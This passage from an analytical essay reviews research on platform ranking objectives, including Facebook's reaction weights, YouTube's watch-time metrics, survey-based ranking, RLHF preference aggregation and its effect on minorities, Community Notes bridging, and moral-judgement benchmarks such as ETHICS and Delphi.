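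Facebook's engineers first gave reactions a high weight because a reaction took more effort than a like and seemed to show that a post had made a stronger impression. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. The company considered giving different reactions different weights worldwide, but dropped the proposal at the last minute. Staff disagreed about whether Facebook should rank emotions at all, and one pointed out that posts that anger people might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes.

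When Facebook finally cut the weight of the anger reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. This is the most useful result of the episode because the change was so narrow. However, Facebook also changed a few other weights in the same period, and the article gives no figures for the effects.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the Post's headline because Facebook had given every emoji reaction the same high weight. In 2020 people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "love" 11 billion times. At five points each, anger would have earned about 2 billion points and love 55 billion. Facebook was mostly rewarding affection, and the damage came from the kinds of post where the angry reactions were concentrated.

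Attempts to push harmful posts down the feed had a different problem. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its models classified as bad, which was enough to demote an average post with a score of a few hundred. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that the scores had no upper limit. A few posts scored as high as a billion, and halving that still left them at the top of the feed.

Facebook did not dispute the weights. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to deal with this. A spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. His answer is fair, but it addresses a larger claim than the one Facebook's researchers had made, which was that the new weights made the feed worse.

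### YouTube, from clicks to rated viewing

YouTube has changed its objective at least twice. Around 2011 its engineers trained the recommender to maximise clicks, and views soared, but many people were moving from one video to the next without finishing any, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. For example, someone looking for a tennis match might click on video after video of fans talking about the match.

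In 2012 YouTube announced that it would favour videos that increased the total time a viewer spent on the site, including on whatever they watched next. Views immediately dropped by 20%, and watch time rose. The company took the increase as a sign that viewers were happier, and noted that it also brought more chances to earn revenue. But a rise in watch time is weak evidence of happiness when the system has just started to maximise it. Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company said the new objective rewarded outlandish and offensive videos.

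YouTube's next objective was "valued watchtime", which *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) describes as the time people spend on videos that they rate four or five stars out of five in a survey. A person who watches 40 minutes of videos she rates two stars and 20 minutes of videos she rates five stars has 60 minutes of watch time but only 20 minutes of valued watchtime.

Viewers may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so YouTube does not rely on satisfaction alone. It also pays people to judge whether videos are authoritative or "borderline", trains a model on their judgements and demotes videos the model labels borderline. In the United States, this cut the watch time that such videos got from recommendations to non-subscribers by 70%.

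A published result can depend heavily on when measurement stops, as with YouTube's earlier demotion of tabloid-style videos. YouTube reported in its post that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2017 account by Cristos Goodrow, who ran the recommender, in which watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks and recovered only later.

### Predicting answers that nobody gave

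Engineers call questions about a single video or post *item-level surveys*. To predict the missing answers, a platform can train a small second model that takes the recommender's predictions of behaviour as its inputs and learns, from the people who did answer, how they relate to the answers. An invented version with three inputs might look like this:

z = 5 × P(like) + 1 × P(finish) − 20 × P("not interested")

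predicted chance of a good rating = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The second line turns any number z into a probability. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking video A, a 50% chance of finishing it and a 1% chance of marking it "not interested". Then z is 0.8, and the predicted chance of a good rating is 69%. For video B the three figures are 4%, 80% and 8%, so z is −0.6 and the predicted chance of a good rating is 35%. The user is more likely to finish B, even though they would probably rate it lower.

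Training sets the weights (5, 1 and −20 here) by gradient descent on the survey answers. Several thousand answers can be enough, because the second model has few weights to learn and relies on the first to describe users and videos. The trained model can then score any video for any user, including people who have never seen a survey. However, two people whose recorded behaviour looks the same will get the same prediction, even if one of them regrets the time spent watching.

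People who answer may also differ from those who don't. Platforms can ask a random sample of users and weight the replies. If young users answer half as often as older ones, for example, each young user's answer counts double. YouTube also keeps some answers out of the training data and checks the predictions against them.

Pinterest, where people collect images, has used surveys and quality labels from human raters, according to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*. It did so because ranking by engagement can promote clickbait, or what its chief executive called the "car crash we can't look away from", as quoted by Social Media Today. One of its models predicts how users would rate the visual quality of an image. The model learns from pairs of images to give the better-rated one a higher score, according to a summary in TheNote's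 *Improving Quality of Recommended Content through Pinner Surveys*.

These predictions can be poor. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation. The same model could also work well for cat videos and badly for politics.

### Claims with public evidence and claims without

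Cunningham and colleagues based their paper on a day-long workshop with 18 people, including staff of seven large platforms. They discussed 20 propositions about ranking and then looked for public evidence on each. Some of the authors work for Pinterest and LinkedIn, so they had unusual access and some stake in the answers.

| Claim | Public evidence | Participants' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by engagement keeps people on a platform | With mostly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram | Several platforms saw lower retention for months or years |
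| Giving weight to quality raises retention in the long run | Tests at Facebook and YouTube | Most thought this true of many quality measures |
| Active engagement, such as long comments, matters more for retention | YouTube's move to watch time | A common observation |
| Ranking by item-level surveys helps retention | No clear evidence | Several platforms had at least one survey model that correlated with it |
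| Explaining recommendations helps retention | No strong evidence | One platform reported success |

The evidence in the first row is less direct than it looks because the feeds that did better in those tests were the platforms' full rankings, which included quality scores and many other terms besides predicted engagement. Much of the public evidence about Facebook was leaked.

Five of the seven platforms said they were already using item-level surveys in ranking, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute found the practice "far from pervasive". Both can be true, because companies that send staff to a workshop on alternatives to engagement are probably more interested in those alternatives than most companies are.

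In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted survey answers about whether a post was worth the user's time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. But companies have a lot of freedom in choosing the survey question. Participants said that it was hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on some five-point scales, and that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial demotion. Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey served partly to defend a judgement the company had already made.

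In this work, even large changes in ranking typically shifted measures of broad outcomes, such as well-being or polarization, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding that platforms have no such effects, because tests on individual users miss, for instance, how a ranking affects publishers.

### Meta's surveys for short videos

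Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has since published figures of its own. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) concerns Reels, a feed of short videos that had relied on watch time, likes, shares and rules of thumb about users' interests. Meta asked randomly chosen users how well a video matched their interests, on a scale of 1 to 5. It reduced the answers to yes or no, which made them easier to model and less noisy but lost the difference between a good match and a perfect one. It then trained a small added layer of the kind described above and compared its predictions with those of the old rules:

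| Measure | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (all predictions that were right) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision (predicted matches that users confirmed) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (real matches that the model found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Together, the figures in either column imply that users said yes to about 39% of the videos. A rule that always predicted "no" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rules Meta had been using. The new model is clearly better than Meta's earlier rules, but more than a third of the matches it predicts are still wrong.

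Meta added the model's output to the ranking score, demoting unlikely matches and modestly boosting likely ones. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2% and violations of the platform's rules fell by 0.34%. The post omits the margins of error and the length of the test. The better ratings are also unsurprising because the new ranking was built to predict this kind of survey answer, so a survey with a different question would have been a stronger check.

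In 2026 Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta published *Retentive Relevance*, which compares three questions put to users of a large video platform in 18 countries. They collected between 58,000 and 77,000 answers to each. The first question asked whether the video matched the user's interests, and the second asked whether it was worth the user's time. The third, which was new, asked how likely the user was to return to the platform for more posts like it.

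The researchers then tried to predict who would come back the next day. They were right 78.0% of the time using only behaviour and background. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83.0%. Adding the answer about interests instead gave 78.2%, and adding the one about time gave 78.0%. Neither was a significant gain.

They built a ranking model based on the new question. It raises a video's score by a fixed amount if the predicted chance of a good answer is above 76%. It lowers the score if the chance is below 38%, and the reduction grows as the chance falls. In the earlier example, video A, at 69%, would keep its score, and video B, at 35%, would lose a little. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by about 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36% and clicks on "not interested" by 2.6%.

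This is limited public evidence that surveys help retention. The preprint of *Retentive Relevance* (2025) reported "substantial improvements" in engagement and retention. The published version reports only "improvements" and adds that a two-week test cannot establish longer-term value to users.

### Whether business interest is the obstacle

If surveys and quality scores are workable, platforms may be limiting their use for financial reasons, and Facebook's documents offer some support for this. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on harmful content, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook stop boosting posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Facebook had tested a similar change on political and health posts, found that it reduced false content, and was adopting it for those posts. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but would not launch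 it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI stands for "meaningful social interactions", Facebook's engagement metric). The company therefore limited its use of the technique to protect engagement.

Defaults also affect whether people use a control. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document that came out in a lawsuit by Massachusetts. It reports that 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to opt in, while 35% kept the numbers hidden when that was the default. A company can therefore offer a control that people say they want and still be fairly sure that few will use it.

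The opposing view is that platforms have good commercial reasons to serve their users' considered wishes. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) argues that the people who run platforms care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement for it. YouTube accepted a 20% drop in views, and Facebook accepted less time spent. An employee in a Facebook training video explained, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

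Stepanov's memo also fits this view if Zuckerberg believed that MSI kept people coming back. The angry reaction is hard for both sides to explain. Facebook kept a harmful weight on it for about three years, and nobody at the company seems to have known how removing that weight would affect activity. Removing it turned out not to reduce activity, so greed alone is a poor explanation for the delay.

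Companies can take a long time to learn how changing a ranking objective affects retention. Facebook once removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than everyone else. Tests that decide whether to launch a change usually run for one or two weeks. A team that relied on them would have removed the quality terms and called it a success, even if the company's leaders sincerely wanted retention. Platforms run some comparisons for six to twelve months, but these are too slow and costly to set every ranking weight.

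I think the weaker link in the optimistic view is the step from retention to what people want.

Bakhshi and colleagues found that people's answers about whether a video was worth their time did not help predict who would return the next day. Regret may take longer than a day to drive people away. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people keep coming back as long as a visit is worth anything to them, so a platform that protects retention avoids only the worst feeds. The new survey question doesn't solve this problem, because someone can expect to return to videos she wishes she would stop watching.

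Bakhshi and colleagues suggest that ranking by users' intentions can resolve the old conflict between growth and responsibility, and their test slightly improved both. But if a change had made people better off and driven users away, the company would probably never have launched it, and outsiders would be unlikely to read about it.

Retention also doesn't measure effects on people who don't use the platform. If Facebook's weights led Polish parties to campaign more negatively, this also affected voters who didn't use Facebook, and no test on Facebook's users would have measured the effect on them.

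## Asking people what they value, and combining their answers

A platform can't learn from behaviour alone whether people wish they had used it differently, so a more direct approach is to ask them. Platforms usually survey people about one post at a time. Researchers have also asked people what a whole feed should contain, which values a post expresses, and which of two chatbot answers is better. Anyone who builds an objective from many people's answers has to combine them into one number, and how they combine them can decide the result.

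### Feeds that people build with time to think

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compares how young American social media users behaved with what they said they wanted. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them to show how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Half the posts in each set came from sources the researchers classed as low-quality: unreliable news sites, conspiracy pages and strongly partisan pages.

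Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more. This is weak evidence of how common such a gap between coins and engagement is, because the researchers selected people who had one. They counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality content and then gave that kind of content one coin or none, and they excluded four people who showed no gap. This test was also loose. With ten coins and eight posts, an equal share is 1.25 coins, so a person who gave one coin to a conspiracy page had not clearly rejected it. The final sample was 20 people aged 19 to 24.

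The interviews that followed are more informative. Each participant picked one of three imagined users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and built a feed for that person from 15 posts, explaining each choice. The researchers then showed them the same posts ranked by their engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled this ranking even less than randomly ordered feeds did, and put more trustworthy sources at the top. Participants talked mostly about balance and accuracy, and only five mentioned entertainment.

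Their feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking. On Twitter, Milli and colleagues had found that sorting by users' stated wishes mainly removed posts from the other side. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Kim and colleagues' participants chose from a pool that the researchers had deliberately balanced, and they chose for somebody else. A person can think a young voter should hear both sides without wanting to hear both herself. One participant placed Fox News next to CNN so that the imagined reader would not be "constantly bombarded with one kind of content".

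Stated wishes may also be aspirations, or answers meant to please the researcher. Kim and colleagues tried to limit this by using imagined users and by never labelling posts as divisive or unreliable in the survey. They also found that participants' coins matched their curated feeds better than the engagement ranking did, so people were fairly consistent. But someone who only wishes they read fact-checks could express that wish in both tasks. Participants didn't have to use the feeds they designed. A stronger test would be to give them those feeds for a month and see whether they kept them.

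Four participants built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a social media company would. The other two wanted educational and trustworthy posts but did not know which news outlets were reliable. A platform that wants to give users the accurate posts they ask for therefore needs its own measure of accuracy, because those users cannot always identify such posts themselves.

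### Different values in the same post

A platform that wants to show someone more posts expressing a value such as caring has to recognise those posts, and people disagree about which ones they are. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans to rate posts from X on the 19 values of Schwartz's scheme, from 0 (not expressed) to 6. Each person rated 30 posts, after some training and a short test. Everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" saw concern for all people in it and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed substantially about whether it expressed humility.

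The researchers measured agreement by rank correlation across the 19 values, averaged over posts:

| One person's ratings compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Another person's ratings | 0.201 |
| The average of everyone else who rated the post | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o trained on consensus ratings | 0.294 |
| The trained model, adjusted to the person | 0.334 |

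These correlations make agreement look lower than it is. If two people each see one value in a post, but not the same one, they agree about the other 17, yet their correlation is slightly below zero. Epstein and colleagues therefore use the correlations to compare methods rather than to judge how well each one performs. On a simpler measure, the average person's rating was 1.1 points away from the consensus on the seven-point scale, and the trained model's was 0.8.

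Training GPT-4o on consensus ratings raised the correlation by 0.129. To adjust the model to each person, the researchers then asked every participant 25 extra questions about posts that had divided earlier raters, and trained a second model to combine those answers with GPT-4o's predictions. This raised the correlation by another 0.040, so about three quarters of the total improvement came from training on the consensus ratings.

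Some of the disagreement reflected the raters' own values rather than carelessness. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. A platform that hires raters with unusual values will therefore get unusual labels, even if every rater is careful. Individual ratings differed most from the consensus for caring, humility and dependability. In the audit by some of the same researchers, X's algorithm demoted caring and dependability, among other values, so that part of the audit depends on labels that people dispute.

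### Merging comparisons into one score

Developers of chatbots usually ask for comparisons instead of ratings. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model on these choices and then use its score as the chatbot's objective. The standard formula for the first step, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a single score:

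P(people prefer A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Since the formula assigns everybody the same scores, it treats disagreement as random error around a common opinion. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when people's preferences differ and the data don't record who made which choice, the reward model ranks answers by *Borda count*, given enough data and no restriction on the scores. This voting rule from the 18th century ranks each answer by the share of comparisons it wins against the other candidates.

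Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda count | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | 0 |

B ranks first, although 60% of people prefer A to B. The last column shows the scores that minimise the usual loss on these data. C is set to 0 because only the differences between scores matter.

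Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain the result with a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The slope of the loss with respect to an answer's score depends on the gap between the answer's predicted and actual win rates, averaged over its opponents. Training stops when the two averages match for every answer, even if the predictions for individual pairs are wrong. In the example, the trained model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time and beats C 82% of the time. The average of 70% is correct, but B actually beats A only 40% of the time.

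Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. Adding C makes B the winner, even though C itself has no chance of winning. If C is a clumsier paraphrase of B, then B wins only because the chatbot happened to produce B's answer twice. Halpern and colleagues point out that chatbots generate such near-duplicates all the time. They describe a fix that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but it requires someone to define how similar two answers are.

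A seemingly minor step in preparing the data can also change which answer wins. Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers before they train the reward model. In the example, A then beats both other answers and comes first, so 40% of people get the answer they like least.

### What happens to minorities

B is a defensible winner because it is nobody's last choice. The Borda count generally favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. This can protect a minority, although critics say it favours bland answers.

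A reward model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons does not protect a minority whose members have much more at stake than everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10. On average, mentioning it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But an answer that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons with one that leaves it out, so the reward model gives it a lower score and the chatbot learns not to mention the grant.

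If the company had collected each user's benefit as a number and averaged the numbers, the chatbot would have learned to mention the grant. But averaging gives more influence to people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous. Comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not by how much, and the researchers proved that no method using only comparisons can always rank answers by average benefit, however much data it has.

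Annotators can also gain by lying, a known weakness of the Borda count. In the first example, the 60% group wants A to win. If half of them claim to prefer C to B, B's win rate against C falls from 100% to 70% and its Borda count falls from 70% to 55%, below A's 60%. The group would need to know how the developers combine the answers and roughly how others will vote, so this is more plausible for an organised campaign than for paid annotators working alone.

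### Keeping the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that a reward model should learn a spread of scores for each answer, wide where people or criteria disagree. They tested the idea on a public dataset in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one:

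| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Spread of scores, both, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Spread of scores, both, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging an answer by the low end of its spread of scores penalises answers that do well on one criterion and badly on the other. This produced roughly half as many failures as the standard model trained on both kinds of data, but accuracy was two points lower. The improvement came from using the low end, since the same model did worse than the standard one when the researchers used its average score. They compared ready-made answers and did not train a chatbot on the new scores, and the models date from 2023.

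Developers can also ask each person for more than one comparison. With only one each, a population of indifferent people produces the same data as one split evenly between strong, opposite views. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in a population and the share of each. A company can then choose how to weigh the types, for example by giving more weight to whoever would be worst off.

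Other proposals change how the answers are combined. A *maximal lottery* picks answers at random, with the probabilities set so that no other mixture would be preferred to it on average. If a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A, all by the same margin, the lottery gives each answer a third of the time. Another approach is to train a separate reward model for each group and use each in proportion to the group's size. *Personalisation* estimates a reward for each user. In the example with 60% and 40%, the methods would give these answers:

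| Method | Answer |
|---|---|
| Standard reward model | B every time |
| Majority verdict on each pair | A every time |
| Maximal lottery | A every time |
| One reward model per group, used in proportion | A 60% of the time, B 40% |
| Personalisation | A for the majority, B for the minority |

The lottery doesn't help the minority here, because A beats each of the other answers and the lottery therefore always picks it. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that, when people choose reliably, the lottery's worst-case loss of average benefit is the lowest possible for any method that uses only anonymous comparisons, and at most about half that of the standard method.

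*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) favours a proportional approach because a single winner cannot represent a lack of consensus. But each member of the minority would still get her least favourite answer 60% of the time, and giving two answers in proportion to their popularity makes no sense if one is false. Personalisation avoids both averaging people's preferences and choosing answers at random, but it can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

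All these examples assume that a reward model can give each answer any score. Real models compute every score from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and others that a simple reward model of this kind can give the lower of two scores to the answer that *every* annotator prefers. This can happen because the unanimous comparison may have little influence on the shared parameters. The proof does not estimate how often such cases occur. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have since shown that reweighting the loss can prevent the failure.

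### Community Notes and approval across a divide

In X's Community Notes, enrolled contributors write short notes that add context to potentially misleading posts. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. This method, called *bridging*, favours content approved by people who usually disagree with each other, rather than simply counting votes. Meta has modelled its own notes programme on X's, according to *Community Notes* (2025).

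X does not ask contributors about their politics. Its software infers their viewpoints from how they rate notes, using this model:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

The rater intercept measures how generously a contributor rates notes. The rater factor and note factor place the contributor and the note on the same scale, which runs between the two sides of the main disagreement. The product of the two factors is positive when the contributor and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept is the approval that remains after accounting for generosity and viewpoint, and X's publication rule uses only this number.

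Suppose "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, the overall mean is 0.3, and all contributors are equally generous, with rater intercepts of 0. A hundred contributors rate two notes. Ninety belong to a camp with a factor of 1, and ten to a camp with a factor of −1.

| Note | Helpful, large camp | Helpful, small camp | Helpful, all raters | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
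| Partisan | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Bridging | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

For the partisan note, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 in the large camp and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 in the small one. A simple vote would rank the partisan note first, but ranking by the intercept puts the bridging note first because the note factor accounts for the approval that came only from the large camp.

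Under the rule described in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if its intercept is at least 0.40 and as not helpful if its intercept is −0.08 or lower. A note in between stays hidden and needs more ratings. X would therefore publish the bridging note and hide the partisan one. A note can qualify without equal support from both camps. In this example, one that everyone in the large camp and 40% of the small camp found helpful would have an intercept of exactly 0.40.

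If only one camp has rated a note, its ratings can't reveal whether the approval is partisan. The loss function handles this by penalising large intercepts five times as heavily as large factors:

loss = Σ(rating − prediction)² + 0.15 × Σ(intercepts²) + 0.03 × Σ(factors²)

Suppose only the large camp rates a note, and everybody in it finds the note helpful. The note's intercept and factor together have to account for the 0.7 that the overall mean leaves unexplained. The exact fit with the smallest penalty has an intercept of about 0.12 and a factor of about 0.58. Until the other camp has rated the note, the model attributes most of the approval to viewpoint, and X keeps the note hidden.

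This caution limits coverage and speed. An accurate note on a divisive post can stay hidden because one camp rejects it, and people keep seeing the post without the note while the system collects enough ratings. *Community Notes* cites research which found that, in at least some domains, notes rated as helpful also tend to be accurate. When the team that built the system tested it on Twitter, people who saw a selected note shared and liked the post significantly less than people who did not see one. This result applies only to people who see a note, not to everyone the post reaches.

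X also publishes the algorithm and the rating data, so outsiders can check the system far better than they can check a feed's ranking. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the algorithm and got the same status as X for 99.7% of notes.

The model is limited to one dimension of disagreement. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses only one "to avoid overfitting" (fitting chance patterns in the ratings) and expects to add more as the data grow. Until then, a note could win approval from both left and right but divide people by religion or nationality, for example, and the model might not detect that division.

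Bridging gives a small group much more power than the Borda count does. In the example, ten people outweighed ninety. This is useful for deciding whether to attach a note, since a note that only one group accepts may persuade few of the people it is meant for. It would be harder to justify for the Pell Grant, where the minority needs information that the majority does not want, so the two groups do not both approve of it.

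### Written principles, and doubts about preferences

Comparisons and ratings record what people choose but not their reasons. Developers can instead ask people for principles. Constitutional AI trains a model to follow a written list of principles, and *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang et al., 2024) drew on public input for its list. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem of aggregation then arises in writing the list, which has to combine people's views. Somebody also still has to use discretion when two principles conflict.

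A participant in Kim and colleagues' study faced such a conflict over a post that was accurate but seemed likely to set the two parties against each other. Majorities might well endorse both "prefer accurate posts" and "avoid stirring up hostility", and their votes would not show which principle should prevail. Discussion might resolve the conflict, because people can explain their priorities and change their minds. Halpern and colleagues mention software meant to support such discussion, including AI mediators that help groups converge on shared positions.

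*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and others, questions whether preferences are the right target at all. One reason for doubt is that what a person would want if rational and informed can differ from what is best for her and from what is morally right, a distinction Kim and colleagues cite from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. In the case of the admissions chatbot, a student from a rich family may correctly say, with full information, that she has no use for the Pell Grant. Because she is right, asking her more carefully would not help the students who need the grant. The mistake is to treat a count of such answers as a decision about what the chatbot should do for its users.

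One argument for using people's preferences is that someone has to judge what is best or right, and a company that stops asking people will tend to substitute its own view. Another is that people are much better at recognising good behaviour than at describing it formally, as Halpern and colleagues point out, so written standards alone would leave out much of what they know.

I find the case against treating preferences as the final target stronger than the case against collecting them. When Kim and colleagues' participants built a feed for someone else, they considered more than their own tastes. One liberal participant kept conservative news sources because the imagined reader might want them. A platform could collect such judgements about as easily as preferences, but it would still need a rule for combining them when people disagree.

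## How well models predict moral judgements

People can usually tell whether an everyday act is acceptable, even if they can't state a rule that covers it. It is fine to pick up a penny from the street, for example, but not to take the cash from a wallet lying there. Researchers have trained language models on large numbers of these judgements and tested whether the models can predict how people will judge new cases. A model that did this reliably would let designers score situations that no formula for fairness or harm covers.

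### The ETHICS benchmark

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples, most of them written by crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Britain. In one part, a narrator describes an action, and the model predicts whether it was clearly wrong. In other parts, the model predicts whether a reason for treating someone differently is reasonable, whether an excuse releases someone from a duty, or which character traits a person shows. For example, "the dog was walked 30 minutes ago" is a reasonable excuse for not walking someone's dog when asked, but "the neighbors don't walk their dog" is not.

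The last part concerns well-being. The model scores how pleasant each situation is, and learns from pairs of situations that people have ranked. The loss is the same one that developers use to train a reward model on comparisons.

ETHICS deliberately excludes moral dilemmas. Other crowdworkers relabelled each example, and the researchers discarded examples with low agreement. They took the longer stories from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. A high score on ETHICS therefore means that a model can recognise what nearly everybody in these countries agrees on.

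The scoring is strict in some parts. For justice, duties and character, a model gets credit only if it answers a whole group of related questions correctly. A model that got each of four questions right 80% of the time, independently, would score only 41%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on an ordinary test and on a harder one, which the researchers had filtered to remove superficial clues:

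| Model | All parts, ordinary | All parts, hard | Right or wrong, ordinary | Right or wrong, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 24.2 | 24.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3, shown a few examples | 39.3 | 32.3 | 73.3 | 66.0 |
| BERT-base | 51.6 | 24.0 | 86.5 | 48.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.0 | 44.1 | 90.4 | 63.4 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 71.0 | 47.9 | 85.1 | 59.0 |

BERT-base, the smallest of these models, correctly predicted judgements of right and wrong 86.5% of the time on the ordinary test for this part of ETHICS, but did no better than chance on the hard test. Much of its success on the ordinary test must have come from clues in the wording rather than moral knowledge. GPT-3, which had no special training on ETHICS, scored lowest of the four models on the ordinary test and highest on the hard one.

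Rewording exposed similar problems in the scores that RoBERTa-large gave to situations. "My cup is half full" scored 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" scored −1.7. Winning $100,000 scored 15.2, but winning $101,000 scored 14.9 and winning $101,101 only 11.5. The model also rated the death of everyone on Earth higher than getting into a severe car accident, so a system that used these scores as its objective would prefer everyone's death. The model had been trained on how pleasant situations are for an ordinary person in ordinary circumstances, and the end of humanity was far outside that training.

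The researchers also asked people in India to label the right-or-wrong test, and these labels matched the existing ones 93.9% of the time. RoBERTa-large's answers matched 90.4% of the time. Similar agreement rates can reflect very different kinds of disagreement, because people may reject a label for a cultural reason, while the model could change its answer over a phrase.

Models were also poor at recognising when people disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 stories that had split Reddit voters and checked whether models were less certain about them than about clear cases. Given one contested story and one clear one, guessing would identify the contested story 50% of the time. RoBERTa-large was right 69% of the time, and the other two models they tested were right 56% and 58% of the time. A platform could not have relied on these models to send contested cases to a person.

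### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, presented Delphi, a model that takes any short description of an act and returns a verdict such as "it's rude". They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million judgements they compiled from four earlier datasets, including part of ETHICS. Many of the situations came from Reddit and from the advice column Dear Abby. The crowdworkers who judged them were mainly educated White Americans, according to the journal version of the work, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

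Delphi could take context into account. It answered "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. Jiang and colleagues tested this ability by adding details to 259 situations. Whenever a detail made people's judgement more or less favourable, Delphi's judgement moved in the same direction. It also matched the size of the change in 74.5% of cases.

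They then measured how often each model's verdict matched the crowdworkers' verdict on examples that Delphi had not seen in training:

| Model | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 92.8% |
| GPT-3, no examples | 60.2% |
| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 79.5% |

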